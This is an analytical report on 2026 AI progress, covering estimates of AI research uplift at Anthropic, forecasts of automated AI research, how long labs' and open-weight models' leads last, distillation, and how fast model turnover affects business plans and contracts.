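1. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so compute multipliers must explain the whole acceleration. If each used to supply half of progress, multipliers must arrive three times as fast for the total to double, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If multipliers supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.
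2. For the search for multipliers, she assumes Cobb–Douglas with equal weights on labour and experiment compute, and no extra growth in experiment compute. The labour uplift is then the square of the first result, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Anthropic needs more and more uplift to keep up the new pace. She guesses that the figure is now about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12-fold, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. But such staff reports have often been too high, and Kwa's estimate from code output was only about 2.5-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued in April that outsiders could not tell what the company's earlier fourfold figure meant or how carefully it had run the survey. The 12-fold figure comes with even less explanation than the fourfold one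 did.

Kwa's figure for doubling the pace was lower, at 3.5, because he applied his formula to research and development as a whole, while Cotra also accounts for the progress that comes from training compute. If multipliers must arrive three times as fast, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 7.4, well within her range.

Her second step assumes that *p* is zero. Lower values require more uplift:

| *p* | Uplift needed for multipliers to arrive twice as fast | Uplift needed for three times as fast |
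|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 |
| −0.2 | 4.5 | 12 |
| −0.5 | 5.8 | 42 |
| −1 | Out of reach | Out of reach |

If AI labour alone makes multipliers arrive three times as fast, *p* can't be −1. It is also unlikely to be −0.5, because that would require a 42-fold uplift, which even Anthropic's staff don't claim. But if the true acceleration is 1.4, METR's figure with other labs included, and AI causes 80% of it, multipliers need to arrive only about 1.6 times as fast. An uplift of 4.6 would achieve that even if *p* is −1.

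Tadepalli challenges the assumption about experiment compute because a lab whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If labour and experiment compute both rise to three times their old trend, a threefold uplift is enough for multipliers to arrive three times as fast. He calculates that this would cut AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. METR's finding that compute did not cause the acceleration concerns training compute, so it does not resolve his objection. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it divides its compute, and a regular series of them could resolve it.

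Cotra's third step depends heavily on how long the faster pace has lasted. If *r* is 1, software used to triple every year, and multipliers now arrive 2.5 times as fast, the necessary uplift starts at about 6 and rises to 11 after two months and 32 after six. A tenfold uplift is therefore consistent with a pace that doubled only a couple of months ago. If Anthropic has kept up the doubled pace for most of a year, either the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than these figures assume, or something besides AI labour has helped. The obvious candidate is extra compute for experiments.

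The acceleration so far is therefore evidence against a very low ceiling, but it doesn't show whether the ceiling is five times the old pace or 30 times, or whether there is one at all.

### Extrapolating forward

Cotra expects the acceleration to compound, because researchers doing a year's work in a month would produce better models, which would speed them up further. This would lead to superintelligence within a year, on what she calls a naive extrapolation.

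The main weakness of this extrapolation is that each further doubling takes much more labour than the last. If multipliers supplied half of progress, they must arrive seven times as fast as they used to for overall progress to go from twice its old pace to four times. Under Cobb–Douglas this takes a 49-fold uplift, compared with a 9-fold uplift for the first doubling. With *p* at −0.2 it takes an uplift of nearly 180, and with *p* at −0.5 no uplift is enough. All these figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Models good enough to supply that much labour may arrive, but the first doubling doesn't show that they will.

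The date also depends heavily on the rate of acceleration. Suppose a lab is 60 index points from superintelligence and gaining 30 points a year. It needs two years at a constant pace, 15 months if the pace doubles every year, and less than a year if the pace doubles every six months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes the same point about forecasting exponential growth. He thinks an AI that can take over AI research is less than 50% likely in 2027, though not by a wide margin.

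Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used several extrapolations to forecast when a lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's findings, gives February 2027. When they also required AI to have been speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later.

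They now all think this will probably happen in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's reports about itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much by November as they now think it has. This miss is a good reason to take the acceleration seriously and also a reason to doubt the model.

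### If chips decide the race

A low ceiling would favour the lab with the largest cluster, even if a rival had better AI researchers. Suppose one lab's AI gives it 1,000 times today's research labour. A rival's AI gives it only 30 times, but the rival has twice as much compute for experiments as the first lab. With *p* at −0.5, the first lab's software improves 3.8 times as fast as today and the rival's 5.1 times. Under Cobb–Douglas, the first lab's software would improve 32 times as fast as today and the rival's 7.7 times.

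Good ideas would still matter if they reduced the compute each experiment needs. A lab that learned to predict the results of large training runs from runs a tenth of the size could test ten times as many ideas on the same chips. Secrets, including records of failed experiments, would also become more valuable. A rival that learned which 90 of 100 promising changes did not work could use most of its experiment compute to test new ideas.

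A lab could also raise this limit by spending its revenue on more chips, but only as fast as it can install them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If compute is the limit, a lab with the best models could lose its lead to a rival that gets building permits sooner.

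## How long a lead over rivals lasts

In 2026 the best open-weight models were usually three to six months behind the best closed ones. The leading closed labs were much closer to one another. On Epoch's index, some of their leads lasted a week or two, and the longest with known dates lasted about three months. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, and the labs have stronger unreleased ones.

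### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time between the day a model's weights became public and the earlier day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. This index combines all the company's tests into one estimate of general capability, using the same method as Epoch's index (Artificial Analysis, *AI Trends*).

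By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64. Amazon Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind. The lag shows no clear trend across these five releases.

An open model's lag is smallest on the day of its release and grows by a day every day after that. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

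Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day in the 2026 period, it took the best open-weight model on its index and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

The test for "significantly better" favors open models. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. That figure fits better with the average capability gap of eight points, which the frontier takes about seven months to gain at Epoch's trend of 14 points a year.

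Open models are further behind in some subjects than in others. In cybersecurity, Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, while British government testers estimate four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photos.

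### Why the answer depends on the test

In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) plotted how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis uses to compare new models. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this forecast because the average lag across 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures had stayed just under five months the whole time. On the coding index, the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other measures it had grown.

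The lag did not reach zero. Raschka's figures for 3 December, the day of the forecast, put the best open model three months behind. The flat average was the better guide, although its 18 measures overlap, since they include the Intelligence Index itself and three narrower indexes as well as individual tests.

The gap in points on the Intelligence Index has closed and reopened several times. In mid-June, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, had the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 51 and Claude Fable 5 at 60. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a much smaller gap on 1 September, but warned that it "resets every release cycle". Later scores from Artificial Analysis fit that warning:

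| Date in 2026 | Open-weight gap (points) | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | 9 | Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 |
| 1 September | 3 | Chinese labs had released stronger models |
| 3 September | 8 | Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 |
| October, old tests | 3 | Moonshot had introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 27 October, new tests | 12 | Artificial Analysis had changed the tests |
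| 11 November | 19 | Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 |

The biggest jump came from Artificial Analysis (2026) replacing several tests in late October, so that 60% of the index now depends on private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on a new test of scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for the best closed model, but it beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The best model with released weights was 26 points behind.

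Epoch had warned that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively to public ones. The October change fits that explanation. But several of the new tests are also harder, which could separate the models even if nobody had tuned to the old ones.

Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to track the lag over several years with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is useful only for a time, until models score near its maximum. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, for this reason in September.

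They therefore divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. For each era, they ran tests typical of the time, which for early scaling were word problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming exercises. They measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era. This catch-up time has halved with each era.

Three eras give only two halvings, which is little evidence for a forecast. The first closed model of an era may also be well behind the frontier by the time an open model matches it. For example, open labs might need six months to match the first good agent, while the leader releases two better ones. The time needed to match each era's first model can therefore fall while the lag behind the current frontier stays at five months, as in Dborin's average.

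Mozilla also fitted trends to METR's time horizons and estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It found that the horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast deserves no more trust than Dborin's straight line. The 5.5-month estimate already looks too slow, since horizons were doubling about every three months by the time of Mythos Preview.

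### Who led in 2026

The table lists the leads with known dates on Epoch's index, followed by the Intelligence Index for comparison:

| Index | Leader | Period | Margin over next lab (points) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex) | 11 December 2025 to 19 February | Under 1 | 10 weeks |
| Epoch | Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 19 February to 5 March | Under 1 | 2 weeks |
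| Epoch | OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro) | 5 March to at least 28 May | 1 to 3 | At least 12 weeks |
| Epoch | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Early September until Claude Opus 5.5 tied it, by 23 October | 2 | Up to 7 weeks |
| Epoch | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | 9 November until GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it, by 17 November | 5 | About 8 days |
| Intelligence Index | Anthropic (five models, from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2) | Mid-June to mid-November | 1 to 5 | About 5 months |

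The changes of leader in February and March mean little. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the models involved are about ten points wide, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were effectively tied.

The two indexes can also rank the same pair of models differently. In September, Lee put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, while Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it five points behind. A month later, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) noted that Anthropic led the Intelligence Index while Google led Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), despite doing badly at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and AI research.

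A high score can also be expensive. O'Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost a tenth as much. Labs could therefore rank differently if their models were compared at a similar cost per answer. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Fable 5.2 is first overall, but OpenAI's models score highest at most cost levels.

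Google recovered quickly after falling behind. According to Mantell and Stewart, its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 on Epoch's index in early September, 12 points below GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, which cut the gap to three points. Flash is Google's cheaper line of models, so these scores probably exaggerate both the original gap and the recovery. On the Intelligence Index, Google was still five points behind the leader in mid-November.

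Meta's distance from the leading models has varied more. Its Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index in April, less than three points behind the leader and about two months after the first models reached that level. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 was about level with GPT-6 Astra on coding. But Muse Wonder, introduced in October, scored only 44 on the Intelligence Index, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). That is 21 points below Claude Fable 5.2 and two below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Another version, Muse Wonder Full, had the best score on one of the index's nine tests, on reasoning about long documents, so Meta's best model may be closer to the leaders than Muse Wonder is.

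### Models the labs have not released

Public comparisons leave out the time a model spends inside a lab. If a lab's delay is the time between its staff starting to use a model and the public getting it, then

lag between internal models = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a follower's public model is 64 days behind the leader's. If the leader waits 70 days before releasing a model and the follower waits 20, the follower is really 64 + 70 − 20 = 114 days behind.

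Known dates allow rough estimates of the delay between internal use and public release. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by the end of March 2026, and Claude Fable 5, a public model from the same family, came out on 9 June, at least ten weeks later. OpenAI had the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem by early September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about ten weeks later. The delay is longer if GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker than the earlier internal model. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners 13 days before the public, but its staff must have had the model for longer. A delay of two to three months seems reasonable for Anthropic and OpenAI, though this estimate rests on one case from each.

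Some releases are also restricted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to approved organisations. Tests of Fable can therefore understate Anthropic's lead in those two fields.

Labs that are behind also have models ready before they release them. Artificial Analysis had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, eight days before its weights came out, so Moonshot was at most 56 days behind Claude Fable 5.1's release, rather than the 64 days between the two releases. If Moonshot otherwise releases its models soon after finishing them, its real lag behind Anthropic is closer to four months than two. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have similar delays, which roughly cancel out, so public scores are a fair guide to which of the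 two is ahead, even though both have better unreleased models.

### How much distillation explains

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

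Reuters's sources disagreed about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official said that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in the question, since the official's view supports tighter restrictions and the developers would rather have credit for their own research.

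The timing of Kimi K3.1 Pro supports the second view. It matched Claude Fable 5.1 within 56 days, while Epoch thinks even a fully informed follower would need about three months. Moonshot had therefore probably done most of the work before Fable 5.1 came out. It could have used Fable 5.1's answers only late in training, though it would have had longer to learn from earlier models. K3.1 Pro's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is also hard to explain by copying alone, because a model that only imitates its teachers should not beat them.

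Other evidence is consistent with distillation having a large effect. Open models' weaker scores on private tests would be expected if they had copied answers without the skill behind them, but tuning to public tests would produce the same pattern. Amazon and Meta can afford far more chips than Moonshot, yet their latest models scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Distillation could be part of the reason, but so could better researchers or different priorities.

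Distillation looks like an important cause of the narrow gap, but not clearly the main one. A better test would be to watch the gap after American labs block the accounts that Chinese developers use. If distillation is the main cause, the gap should widen within one or two generations of models.

### A steady lag can hide a growing gap

Before October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about seven points. The figures for early 2026 are only slightly higher, at four months and eight points. But if the leader speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in points.

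In Raschka's scores, for example, Claude Fable 5 scored about 323 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 about 337 on 1 September, and Fable 5.2 368 on 9 November. On 1 September, a lab whose best model was at Fable 5's level would have been 84 days and 14 points behind. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days and 31 points behind. The second lag was only nine days longer, but the gap in points was more than twice as large.

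Part of this difference comes from the dates chosen. Fable 5.2's release immediately widened the gap but did not change the lag, because the lag depends only on when a closed model first reached Kimi's level. Two intervals between releases are also too few to establish a trend.

The next table shows how much the pace matters for a follower that is always six months behind on Epoch's index. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI. The last column assumes that this still holds:

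| Leader's pace (points a year) | Gap (points) | Leader's time horizon compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (Epoch's trend since September 2024) | 7 | 2.6 times as long |
| 19 (August 2025 to November 2026) | 9.5 | 3.7 times as long |
| 28 (double Epoch's trend) | 14 | 7 times as long |

When the follower's model can handle a three-hour task, the leader's can handle a task of about eight hours at the slowest of these rates. At the fastest, the leader's can handle a task of 21 hours, or more than two working days.

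In the two-lab model, the lag stays steady and the gap grows when the follower has much less compute but keeps learning from the leader. Chinese labs are roughly in that position. Their lag would lengthen if they fell further behind in compute or if the leading labs found a way to make their methods and models harder to copy.

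## What faster model turnover does to business planning

Even if no lab pulls far ahead, the models a firm can buy may change several times before it finishes carrying out a plan. Plans rest on assumptions about what software can do, such as which tasks still need staff and which products a rival could copy. Epoch's index has recently risen about 19 points a year, and every five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. At that pace, the time horizon would double 3.8 times during a one-year plan, rising from two-hour tasks at the start to 28-hour tasks by the end.

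New versions now arrive every two or three months. Todd notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. Claude Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days later. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Releases also come in clusters. In early September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released major models in the same week, according to The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026).

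The table compares this with slower business cycles, assuming that a lab releases a new flagship every ten weeks. The nine months for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip come from *RSI for AI*, and the lengths for contracts and data centres are rough typical values:

| Commitment | Length | New flagships from one lab in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip (Jalapeño) | 9 months | 4 |
| Yearly budget | 12 months | 5 |
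| Building a large data centre | About 2 years, or more if it needs new power lines | 10 |
| Multi-year software contract | 3 years | 16 |

Counting releases exaggerates how often a firm needs to revisit its plans. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculates in *The AI Colander* (2026) that a frontier model keeps the top place for 41 days on average, which would mean about nine changes of leader a year. But most of these changes are small. In *Model Release Exhaustion*, Tunguz finds that jumps of three points or more on the Intelligence Index come about every three and a half months, or three to four times a year. He also finds that the number of models the major labs release each month has stayed flat since November 2025.

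Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, shortly after the first quarter, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index June 2026* (2026). If the money lasted four months, Uber was spending three times as fast as planned. Steady growth in spending can also exhaust a budget early. If a firm budgets for twelve months at its January rate and its spending then grows 27% a month, the money runs out around the end of June.

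### How quickly customers change models

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs AI Gateway, a service that passes applications' requests to models from many labs. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports Vercel's finding that AI models now have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic runs on models less than two months old. The two figures are consistent, because if each model's share of traffic halves every six weeks after its release, and new models arrive steadily, about 63% of traffic will be on models less than two months old.

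When total traffic is growing, a model's use can fall by much less than its share. Traffic on the gateway grew 29% in June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026). At that rate, total traffic rises 42% in six weeks, so a model whose share halves in that time still handles 71% as many tokens as before. Much of the turnover may therefore come from new work going to new models, while older applications keep using the models they already have.

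The data cover more than 200,000 teams, according to Endigest's *AI Gateway production index*, but these teams chose a service designed for switching. Vercel advertises in *AI Gateway is now generally available* that a customer can try another provider by editing one line of code. Firms that buy directly from a lab, or through a large cloud company, probably switch less readily. Vercel also benefits if businesses believe they have to change models often. The six-week figure is therefore better evidence of how fast customers can switch than of how fast the typical firm does.

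Tunguz's customer retention figures are consistent with this. Business software keeps roughly 90% of its customers for five months, which he calls an aggressive assumption, while AI models keep between a high single-digit percentage and about 40%. A six-week half-life would leave about 8% of customers after five months, near the bottom of his range. Keeping 40% would mean a half-life of almost four months.

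Some shifts in usage have been very fast. Claude Fable 5 reached 22% of Claude Opus 4.8's request volume in its first four days on the gateway, before a US government directive suspended access to it. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that DeepSeek went from less than 1% of the gateway's tokens in April to second place behind Anthropic by July. Much of that growth came from consumer applications. Among personal assistants, DeepSeek more than tripled its share of tokens within a month, and Google lost over half of its own.

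There is less evidence about large firms. On the gateway, applications with few requests mostly use a single model, while most of those with over a million requests use 11 or more (Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026)). So heavy users are not limited to one model, but a busy application may belong to a small company. It may also send nearly all its requests to two or three models and only try out the rest.

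The venture capital firm a16z surveyed technology chiefs at large firms and concluded, in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, that reports of an "app apocalypse", in which firms stop buying applications and build their own on top of models, are greatly exaggerated. This matters for turnover because a supplier can replace the model inside its application ten times while a large firm keeps the same three-year contract. a16z invests in software companies, so it has reasons to favor this conclusion.

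Customers also change models much more often than they change their main supplier. New versions tend to replace their predecessors within weeks, and the customer's money often stays with the same lab. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway was 61% in the first index, published in May, 61% in June and 65% in July, although DeepSeek's share of tokens was growing fast. For open-weight models, *AI Gateway production index* (Arora and Zhou, 2026) reports "no loyalty to specific labs". Spending can also move between labs, as when OpenAI's share tripled in a month after it released new models.

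### When a lab's own plans go out of date

The labs have had to revise their own schedules. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux posted that early use of GPT-6 Astra had brought some plans forward by six months, and that his team would ship the products at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, instead of in mid-2027 (Liberty). A software company that had planned to release a similar product in spring 2027 would now launch after OpenAI instead of before it.

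His team builds coding tools, which AI speeds up more than most work, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how realistic the old dates were. But the example shows why a fixed schedule can mislead. Suppose a project needs twelve months with today's tools, and tools that arrive in three months will double the team's speed. A team that starts now does a quarter of the work in the first three months and the rest in four and a half, so it finishes in seven and a half months. A team that waits for the new tools finishes in nine. Starting at once is better, but it would be a mistake to promise customers a date a year away or to hire for twelve months of work.

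Anthropic does not seem to count on a lasting advantage from its current models. Mowshowitz found a warning in the company's securities filing that it will lose without recursive self-improvement. Such filings are supposed to focus on risks, so the warning is not a forecast, but Anthropic would have less reason to include it if it expected customers to stay regardless of its next model.

### What a short lead earns

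A lab has to recover the cost of developing a model while customers will still pay extra to use it. Suppose a model costs $600 million to develop. While it leads, it earns $100 million a month more than it costs to run. Once rivals match it, price competition reduces that to $15 million a month, and the lab retires the model a year after release.

| | Lead of twelve months ($ million) | Lead of three months ($ million) |
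|---|---|---|
| Earned while leading | 1,200 | 300 |
| Earned afterwards | 0 | 135 |
| Development cost | −600 | −600 |
| Result | +600 | −165 |

The lab needs a lead of about five months to break even. No lead with known dates on Epoch's index lasted that long, although Anthropic's lead on the Intelligence Index did.

The lab can lose money even if it stays ahead all year. If it releases a better model every three months and its customers move to each new one, it earns $1,200 million but spends $2,400 million developing the four models. To break even, it would have to develop each one for $300 million, half the original cost. AI-assisted research makes models obsolete sooner but also makes their successors cheaper to develop, so a lab gains only if development costs fall enough to make up for the shorter model lifetimes.

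Growth in demand can also keep a lab with leads this short from losing money. If earnings rise 12% a month through the year, they just cover the cost of the four models. If they grow eightfold over the year, as Todd found frontier companies' revenue was doing in early 2026, they would come to about $3,700 million. That assumes profits grow in line with revenue and each model still costs $600 million, but labs have been spending more and more on training. Fast growth is probably the main reason a lab can make money from such short leads, and they may not be profitable once growth slows.

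A lab's own new model, not just a rival's, can end the premium on its current one. Less than two months after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which matched Fable 5 on many tasks at half the running cost, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. Anthropic kept the customers, but those who had budgeted for Fable 5 could now do much of the same work for less.

### What outlasts a model

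Many businesses do not need the best model, so losing first place may do a supplier little harm. Tunguz found that only about 15% to 17% of traffic to the most-used models on OpenRouter between November 2025 and May 2026 went to models scoring within 10% of the week's best. In one week of August, the average token went to a model scoring 23% below the best. The mix of models in use cost about 50 cents per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* described a similar trend in October.

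This is compatible with the short half-life in Vercel's data, because a new model isn't always a frontier model. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, was among the most used on Vercel's gateway two weeks after its release. Customers can keep switching to the newest cheap model that is good enough and never use the leading one. Tunguz cautions that the data leave out the labs' own services, where frontier models may have a much larger share.

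If several models are good enough, customers choose between them on other grounds. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that capability no longer clearly separates the top models, and that competition is shifting toward cost, reliability and usefulness in real work. A supplier that already runs a customer's email or accounting can add a new model to software that staff use every day. A newcomer with a slightly better model must first pass the customer's security review and persuade staff to change their habits. Records of past work, such as which answers a customer's staff corrected, also stay useful when the model changes, if the contract lets the supplier keep them.

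How well a customer uses a model also limits what it gains from a better one. Liberty suggests treating the advantage from AI as the model's quality multiplied by how well the organisation uses it. A firm that has a model 90% as good as the best and uses 80% of its capability gets 72% of the possible benefit, while a firm that has the best model but uses half of its capability gets 50%. For most firms, training staff and connecting AI to internal systems may bring more benefit than the next model upgrade.

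Better models can loosen this limit, though. In a16z's survey, 54% of respondents said reasoning models had sped up their adoption of AI, partly because the models needed less work on prompts and were easier to integrate with internal systems. Slow organisations may speed up as models improve, so a firm that relies on its rivals being slow could have less time than it expects.

### Which commitments lose value

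Faster model turnover most clearly hurts firms with three-year contracts for one named model, because sixteen newer versions may come out before the contract ends. Heavy customisation is also risky. If a firm spends $300,000 fine-tuning a model that then saves it $40,000 a month, it needs seven and a half months to recover the cost. If a new general model does the job equally well after three and a half months, the firm is still $160,000 short of recovering what it spent.

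Chips and data centres take longer to pay off, but their return depends on demand for compute rather than on any one model. Todd found that compute prices had risen 30% in four months after years of falling by about 30% a year. The investment can still lose money if demand drops or much better chips arrive.

Being able to switch models becomes more valuable as turnover speeds up, but switching takes more than the one line of code Vercel advertises. Bartak (2026), in *I Ship Slower Than the Models Change*, recorded the model changes at his small software firm, Orbyt Labs. For a whole quarter, they forced him to make decisions less than three weeks apart. He lost a day when a government ban took away his model overnight, and a month to a version upgrade he had chosen to make. A team that needed a month for every large step at the frontier would spend more than a quarter of its time on upgrades.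 One firm's experience may not be typical, but it is a good reason to skip an upgrade that brings no clear benefit.

Services that make it easier to switch models can make customers dependent on the service itself. Vercel now offers "virtual models": an application requests a made-up model name, and Vercel's gateway selects the real model that responds. AI Founders' *Vercel's Virtual Models Free You From the Lab* (2026) argues that because the name belongs to Vercel, the customer's lock-in moves from the lab to the gateway. It advises firms to keep the layer that maps names to models portable, and to tie each name to the exact model they have tested.

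Vercel has been adding about ten models a week, more than any firm can try properly, so a firm needs a quick way to reject most of them. Public rankings help only a little, since even the top models fell short when Epoch tried them on its own work. A firm can build a test from its real tasks, with agreed standards for a good answer, and reuse it for as long as it does that work. Suppose the test costs $40,000 to build and saves $15,000 each time the firm compares models. A firm that chooses a model once in three years loses $25,000, while one that chooses three times a year gains $95,000 over the same period.
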